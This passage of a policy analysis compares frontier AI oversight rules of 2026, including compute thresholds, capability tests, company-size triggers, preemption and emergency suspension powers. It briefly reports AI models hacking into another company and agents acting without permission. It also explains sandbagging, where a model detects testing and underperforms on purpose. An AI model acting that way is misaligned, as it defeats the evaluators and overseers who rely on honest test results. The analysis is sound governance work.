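The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold alone. However, the order names nobody else to rule on individual models, so the objection probably holds.

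The federation wants research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take more time and resources, and a startup still wouldn't know whether its model was covered. De Mooy's public screen would solve that problem but wouldn't reveal an error in the secret tests, so there is a reasonable case for adopting both proposals.

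The federation also proposes published criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have early access to models, though the government has never explained how it chose them.

In at least one respect, the public has less information than it did before the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order.

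### A definition in sixty days

The agencies apparently settled the scope of the review in two months, while EU institutions took nearly 32 months to agree on a definition of an AI system. Delegation explains much of the difference, because a few officials could choose a threshold without a vote or a public consultation and change it when models improved.

The order also created no formal duties, so companies had less reason to fight over its scope than they did in the EU or California. The agencies may not have finished the definition. The White House confirmed that the framework was complete but did not mention the classified threshold. The leaked wording leaves "state of the art" and "national security risk" open to interpretation, so the agencies may have met their deadline by postponing the hardest decisions.

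Even if only the definition held up the review, the delay did little harm. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as assumed earlier, it grows by a factor of 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.5, in two months. The June controls also showed that the government could act in the meantime. Leaving out open models and most dangers other than hacking probably weakens oversight more than the sixty-day wait did.

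At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A review that late also cannot prevent an accident during development, however well the government defines a covered model. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents, according to Forlini. Accounts cited by Schwab and colleagues show that AI agents were acting without permission while developers were still testing them.

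## The 2026 bills in the US Congress

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would make oversight of frontier models compulsory. The draft, which also dealt with fraud, schools and job losses, was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill on frontier models alone. Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

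Anthropic drafted a third bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

### Three definitions of a frontier model

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the three state laws. Both count later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total, which closes a gap in the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Anthropic's draft bill sets the threshold at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*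 (2026).

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company test | Annual revenue above $50 million, or $500 million for the heavier duties | None for the basic duties; revenue and AI spending for two heavier tiers | None reported |
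| Developer's own duties | Reports on new models and on incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | The same | Not reported in detail |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers, for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for very large ones | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| Who can change the threshold | Apparently only Congress | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards | Not reported |

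Between June and July, the sponsors kept the compute threshold but rewrote the company test. The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by their total revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued that tying the duties to investment would spare "smaller innovators".

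Suppose a start-up and an established software company have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up had revenue of $30 million last year and $60 million over three years, during which it spent $1.5 billion on AI. The software company has revenue of $2 billion a year but spent only $800 million on AI over the same three years.

| Law or bill | Start-up | Software company |
|---|---|---|
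| California's SB 53 | Shorter public report and incident reports | Safety framework and full reports |
| June draft | Nothing | Safety framework and licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework and yearly audit | Reports on new models and on incidents |

Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to how powerful a company's models are. But a developer has to meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion without selling anything would have only the basic duties.

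The FRONTIER Act would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risks, and to consider improvements in algorithms, even though such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model below that threshold proved dangerous, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities instead and update it regularly.

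### Models between 10^25 and 10^26

According to published estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra fall between the two thresholds. All three models date from 2023 or 2024. Their developers would probably be covered at either threshold because of newer models.

The choice matters more for a company like Mistral, whose largest model appears to be in that range. Mistral would be a frontier developer under Anthropic's draft if it offered its models in the United States, but not under the two House texts.

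Companies can also reach the lower threshold much more cheaply. In 2024, Mowshowitz cited a rough price of $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^25 would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford, and computing has become cheaper since.

Even the lower threshold would probably miss some capable models, such as QwQ-32B from the California Report's list. But a threshold of 10^25 would cover a small model distilled from a larger one with 2 × 10^25 operations. New York's amended law does not cover such a small model.

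### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, criticised the lower threshold on 17 October, questioning whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, and xAI trained Grok 3 with an estimated 46 times as much computing power as the threshold. His claim about start-ups is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the draft also has a test for company size. With a revenue threshold like California's $500 million, most start-ups would escape the main duties whatever the compute threshold. Without such a test, the objection is strong, because the cost of reaching 10^25 is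 low. Start-ups that sell such models in Europe would see less change, since the EU's AI Act already presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk.

Safety advocates objected to other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act on two main points. One is that the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

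The proposals also differ in how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, normally before a court could review the decision. After a fuller finding, the Secretary could extend the suspension for renewable 90-day periods. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model.

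Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft bill would allow a model to be blocked only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

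Anthropic had reason to want a court involved after the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of its models in June. The FRONTIER Act would guard against such action differently, by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose. This protection also depends on the definition. For models below 10^26 operations, officials would keep their other powers but could not use an emergency order unless the developer had derived the model from one already under an order.

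Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. These complaints would apply whether the threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 operations, so moving it would have satisfied Sacks without helping the safety advocates.

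Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and called its proposals "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to critics in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had received the draft and that it didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. He conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Mowshowitz thought the reply addressed details but missed the bill's main problem.

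### How a federal definition can remove state rules

All three texts would preempt, or override, some state laws. Each therefore needs two definitions of scope, one for the federal duties and one for the state rules it would displace. If the second is wider than the first, some developers would be exempt from state rules without being subject to federal ones.

The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. It would not have overridden general laws or laws on how people use AI. But it defined an AI model as a set of weights calculated by machine learning from training data, with no minimum size, although the federal duties began only at 10^26 operations. A credit-scoring formula fitted to past loans meets that definition, so the override could have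 blocked a state law requiring developers to test such formulas for bias during development.

The draft would also have overridden state rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content among those the draft would override, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In that case, the start-up in the example above would have lost its duties under SB 53 and gained no federal ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the override.

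The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might let a state argue that its existing law still applies. The software company in the example would produce lighter federal reports instead of California's safety framework.

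The effect on models below the federal threshold is less clear. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a model on DNA, and a state wants it to publish safety tests and report security breaches. The federal duties wouldn't apply, but the override protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model of any size. The state would have a good argument that it could still require the company to publish the tests, because the part of the override on disclosure depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model, and this model isn't one. The part on incident reporting doesn't depend on that term. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", so the state probably couldn't require the company to report breaches, even though the act wouldn't require it to report them to the federal government.

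Read literally, the FRONTIER Act could also suspend California's requirement for a safety framework for up to a year before replacing it. The override would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. Congress could fix this by starting the override on the same day as these duties.

Anthropic's draft treats state frontier laws much as the FRONTIER Act does, according to Hashim, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft's lower threshold would remove few existing state duties, because the three frontier laws don't cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but it could prevent states from adding stricter duties later.

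### What held the bills up

None of the three texts had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, was pressing the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. The committee does not appear to have held that vote. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, though the July bill carried over much of its frontier section. Anthropic does not appear to have published its revision.

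There is little sign that the definition delayed the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors took seven weeks to turn the June draft into a bill. In that time they swapped the draft's definition of AI, which compared machines with people, for the one in the U.S. Code, and rewrote the company test. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and dropped the protections for whistleblowers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main requirements. The compute threshold stayed the same. Sacks's objection came in October and concerned a text that nobody had introduced, so it can't explain why the House bill made no progress in September.

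The proposal to override state laws caused more trouble. Roll Call reported in June that it had already brought Trahan significant criticism. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups, though they objected to other parts too. The sponsors then narrowed the override to three subjects, which suggests they saw it as an obstacle.

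The election calendar probably mattered at least as much. Obernolte introduced the bill in late July, shortly before the House's usual August break, and members seeking re-election spend much of the autumn campaigning. Four months in committee is a short time for a bill that would create a new regulator, license private verifiers and displace state laws. Even if everyone had agreed on the override, the bill might not have advanced any further by December.

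Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so a member will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both houses in November and will decide which bills the committees take up. They may ask for a narrower override, or for stronger duties in return for the override, and neither change would require a different compute threshold. Trump could still veto the bill.

The next Congress will also be deciding whether to override duties in force in three states instead of one, because New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. The bill's failure to pass in 2026 has kept few safety plans from being published. Even if it had become law in September, large developers would have had until September 2027 to publish the frameworks that California already requires of many of them.

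## Compute, capability and company size as triggers

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to identify models that need extra oversight. The 2026 executive order uses a test of hacking ability instead, and several American laws and bills also use the developer's revenue or spending. Compute thresholds have become less accurate since legislators chose them in 2023, but both alternatives have serious faults.

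### Counting the operations

The approximation behind the earlier estimates of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much work, or four more operations, which makes six.

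Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies

D ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 15.6 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, is a "mixture of experts". Each token passes through only some parts of the network. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers usually count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does, so

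C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

| Model | Training compute | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against the states' 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times the threshold | 38% of the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third of the threshold | 3% of the threshold |

*DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that DeepSeek-V3 substantially outperforms Llama 3.1 405B, even though it was trained with less than a tenth of the processor time. The EU's AI Act therefore presumes that the weaker model poses systemic risk, but not the stronger one. DeepSeek-V3's better performance doesn't make it dangerous, but ranking the two models by training compute puts them in the wrong order of capability.

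The result also depends on how a regulator counts operations. In 2024 no law explained how to treat a mixture of experts, as Hooker complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker recommends including the compute for every expert, because the model's performance depends on all of them. If that meant putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula, the total for DeepSeek-V3 would be 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. But most of those operations never took place, so 3.3 × 10^24 is the better figure under a law that counts operations used in training. The question still matters because DeepSeek kept this design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

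Other differences in counting are smaller. For a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.5 × 10^23, probably because the second figure includes steps that the simple formula leaves out. A gap of about 30% affects only models close to a threshold.

### The case for compute as a first filter

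The fullest defence of these thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They don't claim that compute measures danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to pose more risk. Each of these links is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy". They favour it because of its practical advantages:

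- A developer can calculate it cheaply, and can do so before training starts. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft while the model is still in training.
- Evading a compute threshold is costly. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. By contrast, it can lower a benchmark score on purpose without making the model less useful.
- Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.
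- Large training runs are expensive, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

Heim and Koessler conclude that legislators should attach lighter duties to cruder measures. A compute threshold can justify requiring a company to notify the government and test its model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the company needs. Other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does.

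The argument that compute can be verified is weaker in practice. Cloud companies could check their customers' compute figures, but the largest developers often own their data centres, and Ansari found that regulators still rely on what developers report.

Hooker mainly objects that legislators picked thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 without evidence that anything changes at those levels. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, get worse as models grow, but this happens far below either threshold. Researchers also can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given size. Their formulas, known as scaling laws, predict how well a model will guess the next word, but many practical skills improve much more erratically.

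Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. If crossing one leads only to a notification and some tests, the number doesn't have to mark the exact point where danger begins. That answers most of the complaint that the thresholds are arbitrary, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold.

### How models get better without crossing the threshold

Training methods keep improving, so the same ability takes less compute each year. Epoch AI cites estimates that this efficiency grows by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Three years after Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold, a developer could get the same performance with

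10^26 ÷ 1.8^3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations at the slow rate, or

10^26 ÷ 5.3^3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^23 at the fast one.

The range is enormous, but even the slow rate puts such a model far below the threshold in state law.

Small models show the same trend. Hooker compared models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that the best scores rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The reduction in training compute is smaller than these comparisons suggest, because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to.

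Distillation is a quicker way to get a capable small model. A small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to each possible next word, which teaches it more than the text alone would. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of its teacher's training compute.

Whether a distilled model crosses a threshold depends on whose compute counts. *Scaling with Collapse* lists three figures for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model:

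| What the total includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.34 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's work in producing examples as well | 2.46 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's own training as well | 5.80 × 10^24 |

The largest figure is more than four times the smallest. A law could close this gap by always counting the compute used to train the teacher model, but then a toy model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the EU's threshold too. New York's original approach of explicitly covering distilled models, with some minimum level of ability, would avoid that.

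Developers also improve models after "pre-training", the main training run. In reasoning training, a model attempts many problems and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with added reasoning training and more time to work through each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, though OpenAI has published neither figure.

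DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a better-documented case, was built from DeepSeek-V3, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch estimates that the additional training used a fifth as much compute as the original, for a total of about 3.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, so the model remained below both thresholds despite this large gain.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the larger cases they knew of. That advice is now outdated. In 2025 Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed compute for pre-training. The EU's rules and the House bills count later training too, which is the better choice. But a simple sum counts every operation equally, even though an operation spent on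 reasoning training may add much more ability than one spent on pre-training. It also tends to leave out separate "reward models", which developers train to grade the main model's attempts.

A user can also get more from a finished model by letting it think for longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might then match one above it. Legislators can't simply add this compute to the total, since it depends on how each customer uses the model. The gains level off, however, unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute, and a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times as much.

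Hooker cites an estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be equivalent to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler argue that this needn't change the ranking of models, because larger ones benefit from the same techniques, sometimes more. A company that wants the most capable model therefore still has a reason to train a large one. This is a good argument for using compute to identify the most capable models, but a fixed threshold also has to identify dangerous ones, and an ability can still be dangerous long after the most capable models have surpassed it.

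Epoch AI wrote its analysis with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, whose models these thresholds cover, so its authors had some interest in the outcome. However, they don't argue for scrapping the thresholds, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the most expensive models. Their figures mostly concern published models that others can test.

A single threshold works worst for specialised models. According to Heim and Koessler, biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general ones. A lower threshold for biological models, like the one in Biden's order, is also hard to set. Hooker notes that the model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the order's figure sixfold without appearing to pose much more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data.

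### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold misses some capable models and will cover more and more ordinary ones. Besides its median forecast, Epoch AI published a cautious and an aggressive scenario for the number of notable models above 10^26 operations.

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Cautious | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
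| By the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios differ in how much companies invest and how many of them compete near the top. Epoch counts a model and its later refinements as one model, so a regulator that counted each refined version separately would list more models.

More models must exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations than exceed 10^26, since every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. On the median forecast, the AI Office would have well over 235 models in its top tier by 2030 if the Commission never raised the threshold. The number is growing partly because computing is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a study in which a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in late 2026.

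Legislators could raise the compute threshold to cover fewer models, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler think a regulator should raise the threshold if tests show that models just above it are harmless, and lower it if criminals learn to do more with smaller models or society is slow to build defences.

### How a capability trigger works

A capability trigger avoids the dilemma by measuring the ability itself. Setting one up takes four steps. A law against AI-assisted hacking can serve as an example.

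1. Choose the harm. The legislature might be worried about an amateur shutting down a hospital's computers. Officials then have to work out which abilities that would require, such as finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it.
2. Build the test. It can be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, or an open-ended attempt by specialists to get harmful results from the model. Benchmarks make it easier to compare models, while specialists can follow up on surprises.
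3. Draw out the model's best performance. The testers should turn off refusals, supply the tools a real attacker would have and allow repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.
4. Set the line. Officials might decide that the law covers any model that completes at least half the tasks.

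The last step is less exact than it sounds because luck affects the score. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and a model would complete 45% of such tasks in the long run. It has nearly a one in three chance of completing at least 20 of the 40, which would bring it under the law. With 400 tasks, the chance of completing at least half drops to between 2% and 3%, but someone has to write ten times as many realistic tasks and keep them secret.

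Heim and Koessler accept that capability is more closely tied to risk than compute is. Their objections concern how capability is measured, and the most basic is about timing. Developers can test a model's capabilities only during or after training, when thieves may already have had a chance to steal it. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are still too unreliable to replace these tests.

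Capability tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Once o1 had scored 95% on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, that benchmark could hardly register further improvement. A legal threshold at a fixed score can still work, because more capable models will also pass it. But officials who want a higher threshold for stricter duties need a new test before the models it would cover arrive.

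A capability test that understates what a model can do is more dangerous than one that overstates it. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result considerably, and a test that fails to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A model that fails a task without tools may succeed when a customer connects it to a coding environment. A law that relies on such a test therefore needs to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

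A model may also detect that it is being tested, and could then perform worse than it would in real use. An imitation hospital network, for example, may have too few users or implausible names. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A developer could train a model to sandbag, or choose tests that the model is likely to fail. Briefly training the model on similar tasks may reveal abilities the tests missed, but testers need much deeper access for this than ordinary customers have.

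Someone must therefore be trusted to run the tests. Developers know their own models best but have the most to lose from a high score. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise and that no mature market of independent testers existed. The government's use of a classified test in 2026 and the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are two attempts to address this shortage. Testing every new model this way would be hard, and Transformer argues that it would mean thousands of evaluations of models that nobody has reason to suspect.

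### Definitions relative to the best models

A legislature can avoid setting a fixed threshold by comparing each model with the best available, as the AI Act does in its definition of high-impact capabilities. Another law might cover models "no more than a year behind" the leader, meaning any model at least as good as the best one a year ago. Such definitions keep up with the technology without being amended.

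It would still need an agreed measure. Suppose officials use METR's time horizon, which grows about tenfold a year at the doubling time assumed earlier. If the leading model can manage a 20-hour task, the law would cover models that can manage tasks of about two hours or more. A developer could tell whether its model was covered only after testing it, and only if it knew how capable the leading model was, which a competitor may not have released.

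The more serious problem is that a model can still be dangerous after it falls behind the frontier. If the best model of January 2026 could break into a hospital's network, a model with the same ability released in March 2027 would be more than a year behind, and the law would not cover it. The definition would exclude the newer model whether or not the hospital had improved its defences by then. A relative definition suits duties that concern unknown risks at the frontier, but a fixed test of the dangerous ability is better for a known danger.

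A compute threshold can also be relative to the largest training run to date, and Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of that run. With Grok 3 as the largest, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, just above the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Such a threshold would cover few models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a developer used, as Epoch AI did when it compiled its list of large models, so a regulator would need to collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold.

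Hooker proposes a percentile instead. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including benchmarks for the risks that worry them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU also uses a relative threshold to define the risk of poverty, an income below 60% of the median. Epoch expects 162 notable models in 2030, so regulators would examine 8 to 16 of them. A predictable workload would help a small agency plan and train its staff. However, the result depends on which models enter the ranking. If developers registered a thousand minor variants, the top 10% would grow by about a hundred models. Developers also couldn't find out before training whether their models would make the list.

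### Regulating the company

Some of these measurement problems disappear if a law regulates the developer. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way around the difficulty of defining training compute. A company knows its revenue and research spending before it trains a model, and its accountants already check both figures.

Many safety duties, such as protecting model weights from theft, letting employees report dangers and planning for emergencies, also depend more on how a company works than on any one model. A company-based trigger can cover a developer's distilled models and the models it keeps for internal use, without a rule for counting their compute. It also spares most small businesses. These advantages depend on the law using company size alone, whereas California's SB 53 also requires the developer to have trained a model above the compute threshold.

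A test based only on company size would cover far too many companies. For example, a supermarket chain with billions in revenue and a program that forecasts milk sales would have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes. Counting only spending on AI development would exclude the supermarket, but perhaps not a carmaker developing driver assistance systems.

A spending threshold can also miss developers of capable models, which is the more worrying error. DeepSeek-V3 took about $5.6 million of processor time to train. A company could pay for nearly 180 such runs before reaching the $1 billion in AI spending that makes a developer "large" under the FRONTIER Act. The $5.6 million leaves out staff, research and failed experiments, so this comparison understates what a small developer would spend. Still, a modest company that builds on published methods could produce a capable model without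 coming near the threshold. A revenue test misses laboratories that sell nothing. Companies could also stay under a threshold by moving a model into a separate business, unless the law counts affiliated businesses together.

Transformer argues that user numbers and spending are less closely related to a model's performance than training compute is, and that many such measures become available only after release. This is right about user numbers but less convincing about money spent on training, which rises almost in step with compute.

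| | Compute threshold | Capability trigger | Company-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Known before training | Known during or after training | Known before training, though last year's accounts may mislead |
| Cost of checking | Low | High, with expert testers and access to the model | Low |
| Evasion | Distil a larger model, or spend the compute on answering | Choose easy tests, or train the model to fail | Move the model to another business, or delay earning revenue |
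| Over-inclusion | Large harmless models, more of them each year | Small, if the test reflects the harm | Harmless models at large companies |
| Under-inclusion | Efficient and specialised models | Hidden abilities, and dangers without a test | Capable models from small companies |
| Updating | Easy to change the number, hard to know which way | Needs new tests as models improve | Easy, and a formula can allow for inflation |

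### Combining the triggers

A compute screen followed by capability tests makes sense because the two have complementary strengths. In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 notable models, 10 of them dangerous. A thorough test costs $1 million and detects nine out of ten dangerous models. A compute threshold selects 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and a cheap public benchmark would flag 20 more, including one of the remaining two.

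| Scheme | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 200 | $200 million | 9 |
| Compute screen, then test | 30 | $30 million | 7.2 |
| Compute or benchmark screen, then test | 50 | $50 million | 8.1 |

The figures are invented, and the case for screening depends on them. If the threshold selected only 4 of the 10 dangerous models, the savings would look much less attractive. Improvements in efficiency reduce the share of dangerous models that a threshold catches, which is a good reason for a law to include a second way to cover models. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 did this with a performance test, and the EU's AI Act does it by letting the Commission designate models.

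Legislators can undo this benefit by joining the conditions with "and" instead of "or". Requiring both high compute and high revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, reduces the burden on small companies but increases the number of dangerous models the law could miss. That trade-off may be reasonable for a duty to publish long documents, but it is harder to justify for testing, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

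A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's, reduces over-inclusion by letting developers, who hold the evidence, show that a model above the threshold should be exempt. But it is so hard to prove that a model lacks an ability that a strict standard of proof would make this right useless. The EU requires developers to show only that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which is easier. A presumption does not cover efficient models that stay below the threshold.

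An agency with the power to update the threshold can correct both errors if it may either raise or lower it, but the FRONTIER Act would not allow it to do both. An automatic formula would reduce the risk that the agency does nothing. Hooker notes that the US government adjusts a dollar threshold in consumer credit law for inflation every year, and a compute threshold could similarly follow the size of the largest training run. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override an automatic formula as they learn more about which models are risky.

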